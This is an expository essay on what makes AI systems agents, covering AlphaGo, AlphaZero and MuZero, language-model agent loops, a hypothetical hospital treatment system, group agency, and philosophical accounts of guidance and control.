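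In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap.

### What the successors changed

AlphaGo Zero has fewer parts than AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it uses one network to produce both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. It needs no human games or fast play-outs. The program plays against itself, choosing each move by search. Training then adjusts the network to predict which moves the search chose and who won. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from.

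After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) list several differences from earlier versions but mainly credit the change in the learning algorithm. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

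A larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most probable. The version that beat Fan Hui, which used search and many more processors, had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament. The newer network alone nearly matched that earlier system because training had transferred much of the benefit of search into the network. An observer who saw only the moves would have trouble telling whether a single network or a system with search had made them.

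Two later programs changed how much the engineers had to supply. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. Although the design is general, each trained network is narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a look back at this work, notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

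MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), learned its own outcome model, so it did not need the rules for its planning. For each imagined sequence of moves, the model learned to predict the immediate reward, the eventual result and the move that search would choose. Its internal states only had to contain the information needed to make those predictions accurate, and did not have to match the actual board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator.

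This result is relevant to the hospital, which has no rulebook for patients and must also learn its outcome model from data. It also suggests that an outcome model can guide choices even if it is quite unlike a picture of the world. But MuZero learned by playing a huge number of games in which losing did no harm. Planning also helped it less in Atari than in Go. Its Go rating kept rising with more thinking time, while its Atari scores levelled off at around 100 imagined continuations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari. MuZero still played the Atari games well with a single continuation, which amounts to following the network's first choice.

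### Language models in a loop

Most systems that companies now sell as agents use a large language model (LLM) in place of the Go networks. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) describes an agent this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is any program that the model's output can trigger, such as a web search or a database query.

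If the hospital built its system this way, one assessment might run as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model a text with the goal, the patient's readings and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs, for instance the ward score with readings of 100, 20 and 2.
3. The scaffold recognises this as a request, runs the ward score and adds the result, 0.20, to the text.
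4. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, which may now ask for the outcome model's estimates and then for an order of fluids.
5. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit that the programmers set.

On each pass, the model predicts what text should come next. That text becomes an order only because the scaffold treats certain phrases as instructions to run a program. The growing text serves as short-term memory, since it contains every earlier request and result. For long-term memory, Willison suggests giving the model more tools that can store notes and look them up later. The stopping rule matters because a model that never gave a final answer could keep requesting tests or ordering fluids indefinitely.

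The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object to official descriptions in which such systems "learn" and "remember", because a program only finds stored text and puts it into the next prompt. They are right about the parameters, but a changed prompt can change what the system does. If the text records that the patient had fluids an hour ago and did not improve, the model may output a request for intensive care next. A language model can also process information that no input was designed for, such as a typed note about a faulty batch. It can therefore register more changes than the Stage 3 outcome model can, but it is harder to predict how well it will respond to them.

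The components of Stage 3 are still present but harder to identify. The objective is a sentence in the prompt. The model may never write down a predicted risk for each option, in which case it compares the options inside the network or not at all. At Stage 3, programmers fixed the order of the steps, but here the model's output determines which tool runs next. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that this is one of the features that lead researchers to call a system more "agentic", along with complex goals and little supervision.

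More elaborate scaffolds do not always do better. Kapoor and colleagues tested several, including some that had the model debug its code or reflect on its mistakes, on 164 short programming problems that came with example tests. A much simpler program kept the loop and the feedback from the tests, but only asked the model again when its code failed, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate scaffold, and another elaborate scaffold cost over 50 times as much to run. The models were from 2024 and the problems were easy, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed that planning and reflection might help with harder ones.

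The component that selects tools doesn't need to write text. *System 1 agents* (2026) describes agents for clinical research that treat every decision as a multiple-choice question, which a "decision model" answers. A language model that writes out its requests can fill in a value that the user never gave or request a tool that does not exist, but a model that only picks from a catalogue can't invent a tool. Each of the decision model's outputs is as limited as a classifier's, but the model is part of an agent because its answer determines what the system does next.

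### General models that call specialised predictors

A general language model can use narrow medical models as tools. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* describes a system for cancer care built around GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 could use specialised image models that look for particular genetic changes in pictures of tumour tissue, and MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical scans. It could also search the medical literature and the web.

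The team tested the system on 20 realistic patient cases. It used appropriate tools 87.5% of the time and reached correct clinical conclusions in 91.0% of cases. The full system scored 87.2% on the team's measure of decision-making accuracy, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone.

Much of this improvement probably came from the information the image models supplied. Without them, GPT-4 had no comparable way to find out which mutations a tumour carried, and a doctor without laboratory results would also do badly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much the loop itself contributed. An image model that detects a mutation is as narrow as the ward score and does nothing until something calls it. GPT-4 decides whether the case needs that test and what to do with the result.

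The loop in this system also runs through the tools, not the patients. GPT-4 receives the results of its searches and requests, so it can change course during a case. But nobody carried out its treatment plans, so it received no patient responses to them. *Precision oncology*, a review of the field, found only this one study with direct evidence for autonomous agents that combine planning and closed-loop execution. The Stage 3 system has less flexible software but a wider loop, because its orders change the readings it receives next.

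### Control added to a predictor

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares such systems with brains. Brains evolved to control bodies, and they make predictions because this improves control. Engineers usually build language-model agents in the opposite order, first training a network to predict text and then adding programs that turn its text into action. The paper calls the boundary between the network and these programs the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's division between mind and body, though it makes no claim about minds.

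Besides carrying out actions, the programs outside the cut determine which tools are available, what the system remembers, when it tries again after an error and when it stops. The network receives information about any of this only if a program writes it into the text. Whether there is a cut does not depend on how the network was trained, so a system whose model was trained by trial and error can also have one.

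Training a predictor first and then adding the components that make it an agent has advantages. Human writing records how people solve problems and correct mistakes, so a network that predicts it well starts with a lot of practical knowledge. Developers can also log every request and block dangerous tools without retraining the network.

Passing everything through the same narrow channel causes problems. Small changes in the wording of a prompt or the format of a tool's description can change what the system does, even when the meaning is the same. A model may therefore look less capable than it is until somebody improves the scaffold, which makes its risks harder to judge in advance. The explanations a model writes between its requests may not reflect what produced those requests. A network that learned from records of people's actions may also be poor at judging how its own actions will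 turn out.

The ward score passes even less information to the controller, only a single number. A score of 0.20 looks the same whether the lactate result behind it is new or a day old, so the controller can't adjust for the added uncertainty.

The paper describes three designs, which differ in where control lies:

| Design | Where control lies | Main gain | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | With people and strict outer programs | Useful forecasts, plans and checks without independent action | People may rely on it too much, or bad advice may steer them |
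| Cartesian agent | Split between the network and the surrounding programs | Quick to build, with modular tools and visible requests | Sensitive to the scaffold, and errors can build up over long tasks |
| Integrated agent | Mostly inside the trained network | Better adjustment to the results of its own actions | Harder to limit or inspect, and harder to train |

On the ward, a bounded service would show doctors the table of losses and let them decide what to order. The paper puts Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI in this group. A Cartesian agent would be the language-model loop with permission to place orders. An integrated agent might be a single network that had learned from the results of its own orders and chose treatments directly from readings. Nobody could inspect that network and find a list of options or a loss of 8 for intensive care.

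The paper predicts that control will move into the network unless people resist it, because developers increasingly train models on the results of whole sequences of tool use. A model trained this way can learn when to stop or try again without being told by the scaffold. AlphaGo Zero is an example, since training moved much of the benefit of search into its network. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and practice games are very easy to generate. The paper notes that integrated systems remain expensive to train and less widely used, and it reports no new experiment that would settle which design will prevail.

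The three designs also differ in how easily an investigator can answer questions about agency. In the Stage 3 system, the investigator can read the objective and change one estimate to see whether the order changes. With an integrated network, the investigator would have to infer the objective and the estimate's effect on the order from behaviour or from millions of parameters.

### The number of models

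Some official definitions make agency depend on how many parts a system has. Osmond and Jego compared eleven legal and policy documents and report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several smaller agents. A European Commission report on the industry similarly describes agentic AI as "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask".

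Osmond and Jego call this a categorical error. In their view, a single language model that runs in a loop and can write to a live database is highly agentic. Several models that only pass messages to one another, with no tools and no loop, may have very little effect on the world. Similarly, a powerful model that answers one question at a time has less agency than a weaker one that runs in a loop and has permission to act.

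The hospital and AlphaGo examples both suggest that the number of parts doesn't determine whether a system is an agent. The hospital system could have fifty models at stage 2 without selecting anything. AlphaGo Zero had one network where AlphaGo had several, and it was no less an agent. Counting parts is also arbitrary, because an engineer can often merge two networks into one, or split one into two, without much change in what the program does.

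The number of parts may still matter for safety. Hyland and colleagues argue for building systems from many agents with deliberately limited abilities, so that no agent combines access to private data, access to untrusted web pages and a way to send messages out. They warn that this protection fails if the coordinator has access to everything, because it then becomes the powerful agent the design was meant to avoid. Their argument is about how to limit a system that acts, and it doesn't imply that the number of parts determines whether something is an agent.

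Osmond and Jego also deny that autonomy comes in degrees. They see the step from a single answer to a loop with tools as a difference in kind, whereas Kapoor and colleagues treat agency as a spectrum. The two views can be reconciled, because a program usually either has a loop or doesn't, but loops differ greatly in how many options they offer, how long they run and how much they can change.

Having a loop and a tool is also not enough to make a system an agent. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) defines an agent as "a decision-maker in a closed loop", so the system must also make decisions. The paper's main example is a system that looks after the batteries of a fleet of self-driving vehicles. When a battery overheats, a planner proposes a cause and some possible actions, and a simulation estimates the risk. If the risk is too high, the system limits the vehicle's power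 and alerts an operator. Other components check each request, record it and halt everything if a check fails. Removing the record would make the system less reliable, but it would still choose actions by their likely results. If the Stage 1 alarm ran every 15 minutes and could page a nurse, it would have a loop and a tool, but it would still not be a decision-maker.

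## Whether a whole can be an agent when its parts are not

None of the components at Stage 3 is an agent, since each does only one mechanical job, such as estimating a risk or finding the smallest of three numbers. That suggests a simple argument against the whole system:

1. No component of the system is an agent.
2. Things that are not agents cannot form an agent, however engineers join them.
3. Therefore the system is not an agent.

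If the second premise were true, people would not be agents. List cites Dennett's description of a human body as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each "a mindless mechanism, a largely autonomous micro-robot", with no extra ingredient. The premise can look plausible after Stage 2 because adding more predictors achieved nothing there.

The premise fails even if living cells are agents of a modest kind. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) counts a bacterium that swims towards food as an agent. But cells consist of molecules, and hardly anyone thinks that a water molecule is an agent. To keep the premise, one would have to believe that people have a non-physical ingredient or that even the most basic physical parts are agents.

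The comparison with people proves that parts without agency can form an agent, but not that the hospital's parts do. Whether a particular assembly is an agent depends on how its parts work together. A person's hundred trillion cells, spread over laboratory dishes, would pursue none of that person's goals. List concludes only that a mechanical make-up does not by itself disqualify an AI system.

### Levels of description

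A critic might grant this and still object that the Stage 3 system is just a mechanism, and that its "goals" are a convenient shorthand. List replies that the same thing can have several correct descriptions at different levels, so a lower-level description does not make a higher-level one false. A neuroscientist may describe a voter as a network of firing neurons, while a political scientist describes the same voter as someone who prefers one party. Similarly, a computer is both a set of microchips with electricity flowing through them and a machine running software.

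Suppose a doctor asks why the patient at 0.20 received fluids. Answering that fluids had the lowest loss, at 15, would be more useful than listing the voltages in the server, though an engineer could in principle do that. The explanation in terms of loss would still be correct if the hospital moved the software to a server with entirely different voltages. The doctor could also use it to work out what would have changed the order, such as a cheaper intensive care bed.

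List does not count every system that can be described as goal-directed as an agent. A chess computer can be described as choosing the move its objective ranks highest, or as a machine that follows a fixed rule from each position to the next. List considers the second description just as adequate and by some standards simpler, so there is no need to view the computer as making choices. The same reasoning applies to a thermostat.

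The Stage 3 system, with its three options and one line of code for choosing, looks rather like the chess computer. List mentions the possible objection that a rule that refers to the objective still involves the idea of choice. The hospital could avoid mentioning the objective by writing out a table with an order for every combination of readings. But it would have to write a new table whenever a cost changed, whereas the rule "order whatever has the lowest loss" would still apply. The goal-directed description therefore has a small advantage at Stage 3, which would grow if the system had hundreds of treatments to choose from and costs that changed every hour.

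### Organised groups

People also describe wholes such as companies, courts and states as agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) applies his belief-and-desire test for intentional agency to them. A company can pass this test if it has a sales forecast, a profit target and departments that act on both.

List's argument that such groups really are agents has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of how some groups behave without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, model a firm as a single agent that maximises profit. The second is that if we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, just as physicists have reason to believin gravity because their explanations need it.

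The argument covers only groups for which this kind of explanation is necessary. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because nobody would learn anything by treating them as one. List holds that even workers on strike, who act together and may share an intention, are still separate agents rather than one group agent.

### Three models and one diagnosis

Organisation matters partly because combining consistent sets of judgements can produce an inconsistent set. Suppose the hospital has three models that each answer three yes-or-no questions about a patient, and it defines sepsis as an infection together with organ failure.

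| | Infection | Organ failure | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority results are inconsistent even though each model's own results are consistent. They are positive for both conditions but negative for the diagnosis that the two conditions together define. A controller that followed the majority on every question might order antibiotics for the infection and support for the failing organs, but withhold the emergency treatment for patients who have both.

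List and the philosopher Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. They argue that any plausible procedure about as simple as majority voting can produce inconsistent results if it settles each question only from the members' answers to that question.

The hospital could avoid the contradiction by taking a majority vote of the models only on infection and organ failure, and then deriving the answer on sepsis from those two results. The system's answer on sepsis would then be yes, although two of its three models output no. The models' answers on sepsis would not be enough to determine the system's answer. If models B and C had output no for both conditions, the three answers on sepsis would still be yes, no and no, but the system's answer would be no.

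The system can reach a conclusion that none of its models reaches. Suppose the definition also required low blood pressure, and each model marked a different condition as absent and the other two as present. Each condition would pass by two votes to one, so the system would diagnose sepsis even though all three models would output "no sepsis". The system's answer still cannot change unless at least one model's output changes, a relation philosophers call supervenience. But the answer depends on the whole pattern of outputs and on the rule that combines them.

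Probabilities are easier to combine. If the models assign probabilities of 1 and 0 instead of yes and no, their averages are 0.67 for infection, 0.67 for organ failure and 0.33 for sepsis, which are coherent. The contradiction returns if someone applies a threshold of 0.5 to each average separately. A controller eventually has to decide whether to order a treatment, so the hospital still needs a rule that accounts for how the three questions are connected.

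Three models with a good voting rule can produce a coherent diagnosis, but together they are still only a better predictor, not an agent, because they have no options to compare and no objective.

The analogy between groups and the hospital system also has an important limit, because a company's members are people, who were agents before they joined, whereas the components at Stage 3 are not agents. List acknowledges the related difference that human beings make up a group agent but usually only design and operate an AI system. Companies are therefore evidence that a whole can have goals and judgements that differ from those of its parts. The evidence that parts with no goals can form a whole that has them comes from Dennett's cells instead.

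### Doubts about group agents

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues that there are no group agents, only individuals who coordinate their intentions, as early humans did when they hunted an antelope together and each took on a role. She considers treating a company as one agent only a convenience that shortens explanations. The laws of thermodynamics are also shorter than a description of every particle in a gas, and physicists can derive them from the behaviour of the particles.

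Spiegel also rejects the inference from the discursive dilemma to what List and Pettit call a group's "mind of its own". If a vote produces a contradiction, one could simply conclude that the group has failed to form a joint view. Its members could then relax one of their requirements or adopt another rule.

She is right that the dilemma does not prove the existence of a group mind. In the hospital, a single line of code resolves it. The comparison with thermodynamics is less damaging to List's view, because a property can be real even if it can be explained at a lower level. A gas still has a temperature even though physicists can explain it by the motion of particles.

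Her objection also works differently for the hospital system, because she can explain what a company does by the intentions of the people in it, but the ward score and the outcome model have no intentions to coordinate. If the Stage 3 machinery has a goal, that goal must belong to the combination. Spiegel could still say that the only real goals are those of the people who built the machinery, and someone who holds that view will treat it as the builders' tool.

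### Predictors as members of a larger agent

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) try to describe mathematically how smaller agents could form a larger one inside a single neural network. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and assume that it favours the outcomes it considers likely. They measure its welfare from an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, because developers usually train language models to maximise the same quantity.

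To combine agents, they multiply the probabilities, with a weight for each member:

P(o) = (1/Z) × ∏ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, and βᵢ is that member's weight. The weights sum to one, and Z makes the combined probabilities sum to one. A member gains from joining if its average welfare is higher when outcomes follow the combined distribution than when they follow its own.

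Lee and colleagues prove that two members who disagree about a yes-or-no outcome cannot both gain welfare when their predictions are combined. Suppose one member estimates a patient's risk of deterioration at 0.20 and the other at 0.40. With equal weights, the combined risk is about 0.29. Both members think the patient will probably stay well, so each gains only if the combined risk is lower than its own estimate. The member that estimated 0.40 therefore gains about 0.04 in welfare, while the member that estimated 0.20 loses about 0.12.

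With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. For example, two predictors might estimate why a patient collapsed. The first gives heart failure a probability of 0.699, infection 0.300 and bleeding 0.001, and the second gives the same numbers with infection and bleeding swapped. Each gives almost no probability to the other's second most likely cause, so the combined probability of heart failure rises to about 0.95, and both members gain about 0.09. For some other sets of members, no choice of weights benefits all of them. Lee and colleagues also show that averaging the probabilities can never benefit some members without harming others.

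Another of their theorems concerns personas, which are patterns of behaviour that a language model can adopt. If developers give more weight to a helpful persona but keep the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, either other helpful components must lose weight or an opposing one must gain it. The theorem might explain why training a model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to elicit.

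These results do not show that agents can arise from parts that are not agents, because the members are agents by definition. The definition is also very broad. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a combination of different ones. For instance, two members at 0.10 and 0.36, weighted equally, would produce exactly the ward score's 0.20, but that is no reason to conclude that its four-term formula contains two bargaining agents. The ward score also gives no reason to accept that predicting an outcome means favouring it. Lee and colleagues caution that the members need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a real network.

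### Beliefs and desires in a language agent

Language models with added memory offer a stronger case for agency in the whole. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some of these systems have beliefs and desires, even if the language model alone does not. They compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but is not the person.

The main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. As the character moves around the town, a program records its observations as sentences in a file called the memory stream. Every night the language model uses the character's goals and important memories to write a plan for the next day, which the character can revise when something unexpected happens. The model also draws general conclusions from the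 memories, such as what the character values.

One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like, then used their answers in its plans. An observer could predict much of this by assuming that the character wanted a successful party and believed that asking people would help.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check the example against several theories of mind. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, beliefs and desires are inner states that have a meaning, cause behaviour and roughly follow the rules of everyday psychology. A sentence in the memory stream has a meaning and affects what the character does next. Other accounts require only that the character tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, or that its beliefs and desires make sense of its behaviour.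 The party planner seems to meet these weaker conditions too.

Theories that tie belief or desire to conscious experience give a different answer. On one of them, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a system that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that people could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether the aliens were conscious. They add that, on most theories, belief and desire do not require consciousness.

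Another objection concerns the stored sentences. Suppose a programmer changes the memory so that it negates each sentence when saving it and negates it again when reading it out. The file would contain "You do not want a party", but the character would go on inviting guests as before. So the file's wording alone doesn't determine what the character wants. This counts against identifying a desire with a particular sentence, but not against identifying it with the role that the stored information plays in the whole system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely mostly on that role.

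It is less clear how reliably the sentences play their role. The surrounding program can put a memory into the prompt but cannot make the language model act on it. List notes that language models may give inconsistent answers to differently worded prompts, which would count against their having stable beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to be more regular than the model inside it, because the memory stays the same from one prompt to the next. That is plausible, but a single well-organised party is weak evidence for it. A better test would be to change one memory, such as the date of the party, and check whether the character's invitations, plans and answers changed accordingly.

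The same reasoning applies in a simpler form to the hospital. The outcome model's estimate of 0.14 works somewhat like a belief about fluids because the controller uses it to choose an order. It would not work that way if it only appeared on a screen that nobody read. So a component with no beliefs can produce a number that functions as a belief of the system, though one much less connected to other beliefs than the party planner's.

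### Emergence from interaction

Miehling and colleagues claim more broadly that a system can have a high level of functional agency even if its components have little. They describe three ways this might happen. Tools could let components explore their surroundings and form better concepts, as a child learns what "round" means by both seeing and touching a ball. Components that keep correcting their predictions, and act to test them, could learn what causes what. Components that share confidence estimates with one another could become better at detecting their own mistakes.

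They also give an example in which one language-model agent divides up a task and assigns part of it to another, so the pair has set itself a subgoal that no person specified. Each agent only looks for ways to reach a goal it has received, but the pair has some freedom over its goals.

The evidence for these claims is mostly indirect. The paper is a position paper that reports no new experiments and relies heavily on research about infants, brains and human groups. It is uncertain whether the findings about brains apply to software, since they acknowledge that no current agentic system is known to use the layered process of prediction and correction that they describe. They also say that engineers have to design for emergence. More interaction does not always help, since Kapoor and colleagues found that elaborate scaffolds did no better than simple retries on easy programming problems.

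They also argue only that existing agency can increase, and don't claim that agency can arise where there was none. The components they have in mind are language models with tools, which by their own definition already have a low level of functional agency. They attribute no agency to the tools.

The hospital provides a small example of the missing step. When the record shows that fluids have failed, the outcome model alone would change a number but order no treatment, and the controller alone has no information about fluids. Together with the objective, they switch the patient to intensive care. Only the whole system can adjust a treatment to its expected results. This is emergence only in a mild sense, because an engineer could have predicted it from how the components are connected. That may be enough for agency, since none of the accounts considered so far requires a system to surprise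 its designers.

A convincing test of stronger claims would compare a system with its best component, give both the same information and computing time, and then change the effects of their actions. If only the whole system adapted, the interaction between its components would explain the difference.

### Where the agent ends

If the whole is an agent, someone still has to specify what it includes. The controller selects the order, the software supplies everything the controller needs, and the hospital and its staff built the software and carry out the treatment.

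The controller is the weakest candidate for the agent. It picks the smallest of three numbers and would do the same whatever the numbers represented. Its output is a choice about a patient only because of the outcome model and the objective, so the agent's boundary should include at least those. For the same reason, the Cartesian cut between a language model and the programs around it lies inside the agent.

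Barandiaran and colleagues think that a genuine agent must draw its own boundary. An observer can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but nothing about these objects holds them together as a unit. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would be an agent who needed another observer, and so on without end. They therefore set three conditions:

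- individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its environment by its own activity;
- interactional asymmetry: the system itself adjusts how it and its environment affect each other;
- normativity: it makes these adjustments according to a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet.

They test the conditions on simple cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
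| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten while its mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The asymmetry condition doesn't require the agent to supply the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. A person who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as one who slips, but only the diver brought the fall about. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference with three equations:

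dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment influence each other. In the third, p stands for some of the conditions that govern this influence, and the system changes them at certain times. For the diver, p includes contact with the ground, which the jump removes.

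A system meets the individuality condition only if it consists of processes that keep one another going. Each process depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one, and would run down if isolated. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together. This mutual dependence also gives the cell its norm, because some conditions allow the cell to continue and others destroy it.

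The Stage 3 software does poorly by the standards of this account. If somebody deletes the outcome model, the ward score remains on the server and works as well as before. The hospital wrote the objective, and the software keeps running whether patients recover or die. It comes closest to meeting the asymmetry requirement, since its orders change the conditions under which a patient's readings develop. But the regulation in Stage 3 comes from a part that follows a fixed norm, and Barandiaran and colleagues rule out such a "central controller" because it would act on the system from outside.

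The hospital with its staff is a better candidate. Its staff treat patients, and the treatment brings in money, which pays the staff and keeps the building open. If enough of this stops, the hospital closes. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and allow that social habits and other processes could form a self-sustaining network. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still traces agency to self-maintaining organisation, from the simplest protocells to human autonomy.

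Other accounts let the boundary depend on what someone wants to explain, so the correct answers to different questions can require different boundaries. To explain why a patient received fluids and not intensive care, one need only consider the software, with its predictions and costs. To explain why antibiotics were never an option, one has to include the people who wrote the list. To explain why the system kept ordering a faulty batch of fluid, one has to include the staff who did not record the fault.

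This approach is open to the complaint about endless observers, but it matters mainly for a theory of how agency first arose. People who are already agents can draw a boundary around a piece of software without explaining their own origin. Once the boundary is fixed, whether a given change alters the system's choices is a matter of fact rather than opinion, as with the mouse and the cheese.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm would draw the boundary more widely. List reports that Nyholm sees such machines as partners in a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does. List answers that a system that acts only when prompted may still make choices while it is active, like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. Both descriptions can fit the ward. While a doctor approves every order, the doctor and the software together determine the treatment.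 If the doctor goes home and the software keeps ordering overnight, the collaboration explains how the software came to be running, but its estimates and objective explain what it orders.

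## What it takes to control one's own behaviour

After the doctor goes home, the Stage 3 system orders a treatment, checks the patient's readings an hour later and orders something else if necessary. It therefore has some control over the patient's risk. This does not establish whether it also controls its own ordering of treatments, because a system can control a quantity without controlling its own behaviour.

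*The Things We Do* gives the example of cruise control, which keeps a car at a steady speed without help from the driver. If the car slows on a hill, the device opens the throttle, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. But it would hold that speed even with a child in the road, whereas a driver can decide to stop holding it. A sailor with a broken rudder has the opposite problem, because he can turn the wheel as he chooses but the boat still drifts with the current.

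### Frankfurt on guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is something an agent does, rather than something that merely happens to it, when the movement is under the agent's guidance. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but she is still guiding it if she is ready to brake or steer when needed.

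Many other philosophers define an action by its cause, typically an intention or a combination of belief and desire. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's account as an alternative to these theories, which have trouble with cases where the cause produces the movement in the wrong way. In an example from Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the companion hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused his grip to loosen, but he did not guide the movement.

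Guidance does not require sophisticated thought. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Frankfurt's point, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and their movements serve to take it from one place to another. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the walk would be something that happened to the spider. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quotes Frankfurt as holding that the same contrast exists in humans.

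A process can adjust to circumstances without the individual guiding it. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the eye makes the adjustment, not the person. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler treats the distinction between processes that an individual guides and those that occur without its guidance as the key to understanding agency.

The hospital system can make both kinds of adjustment. Suppose the fluid runs through a pump that pushes harder when the tube narrows. This is like the widening of the pupils, because the pump adjusts regardless of the objective. The system also stops ordering fluids when the risk has fallen. It makes this adjustment by comparing losses, which involves the outcome model, the objective and the controller, so this is a better candidate for guidance by the whole system.

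*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* proposes a test that also covers robots and teams. A movement is a system's own if it comes from a part whose proper function is to produce behaviour that serves the function of the whole system. The controller's job is to select orders that serve the system's purpose, so its orders would count as the system's own. But this test is easy to pass, since a thermostat's switch serves the heating in much the same way.

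### List's three conditions

List asks for more than guidance. He is interested in free will, which he defines by three conditions:

- intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take;
- causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

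Controlling one's own behaviour in this sense does not require an agent to break the laws of nature or to have shaped its own character from the beginning, which no person has done.

A state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that state, the agent would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

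List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not raise it if he did not intend to vote yes, and he would raise it at a similar meeting if he had the same intention. The exact pattern of activity in his neurons is too fine-grained to make the difference, because his arm would still have gone up if slightly different neurons had carried the same intention.

The Stage 1 alarm has a similar structure. It sounds for the patient at 0.20 because its threshold is below 0.20, not because the threshold is exactly 0.15. Any threshold below 0.20, such as 0.18, would make it sound for this patient and for others with the same risk, while a threshold of 0.25 would keep it silent.

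At Stage 3 the corresponding state is the objective, which multiplies the predicted risk by 100 and adds the cost of the treatment. Changing the multiplier changes the order:

| Multiplier | Loss from watching | Loss from fluids | Loss from intensive care | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.4 | 8.8 | Watching |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 16 | Fluids |
| 150 | 30 | 22 | 20 | Intensive care |

The system orders fluids for this patient if the multiplier is between about 17 and 117, and issues a different order otherwise. The same is true for any patient with the same predicted risks and costs.

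The threshold and the objective both pass the two counterfactual tests, but they affect behaviour differently. Raising the threshold makes the alarm sound less often, regardless of the effect on patients, while a higher multiplier in the objective makes the system choose whichever treatment on its list best fits the new priority.

But orders can covary with an objective without being guided by it. Suppose a typing error in the objective crashed the controller and left the actuator repeating its last order. If the same error always had the same result, the system could pass both counterfactuals, yet the objective would cause the orders in roughly the way the climber's desire loosened his grip.

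### The thermostat's set point

A thermostat also seems to pass this test. If it is set to 21 degrees, it turns the heating on in a room at 19 degrees. It would not do so if it were set to 17, and it would do so in another room at 19 degrees if it were set to 21. The set point is therefore a difference-making cause of what the thermostat does, according to the two counterfactuals, but hardly anyone would say that a thermostat controls its own behaviour.

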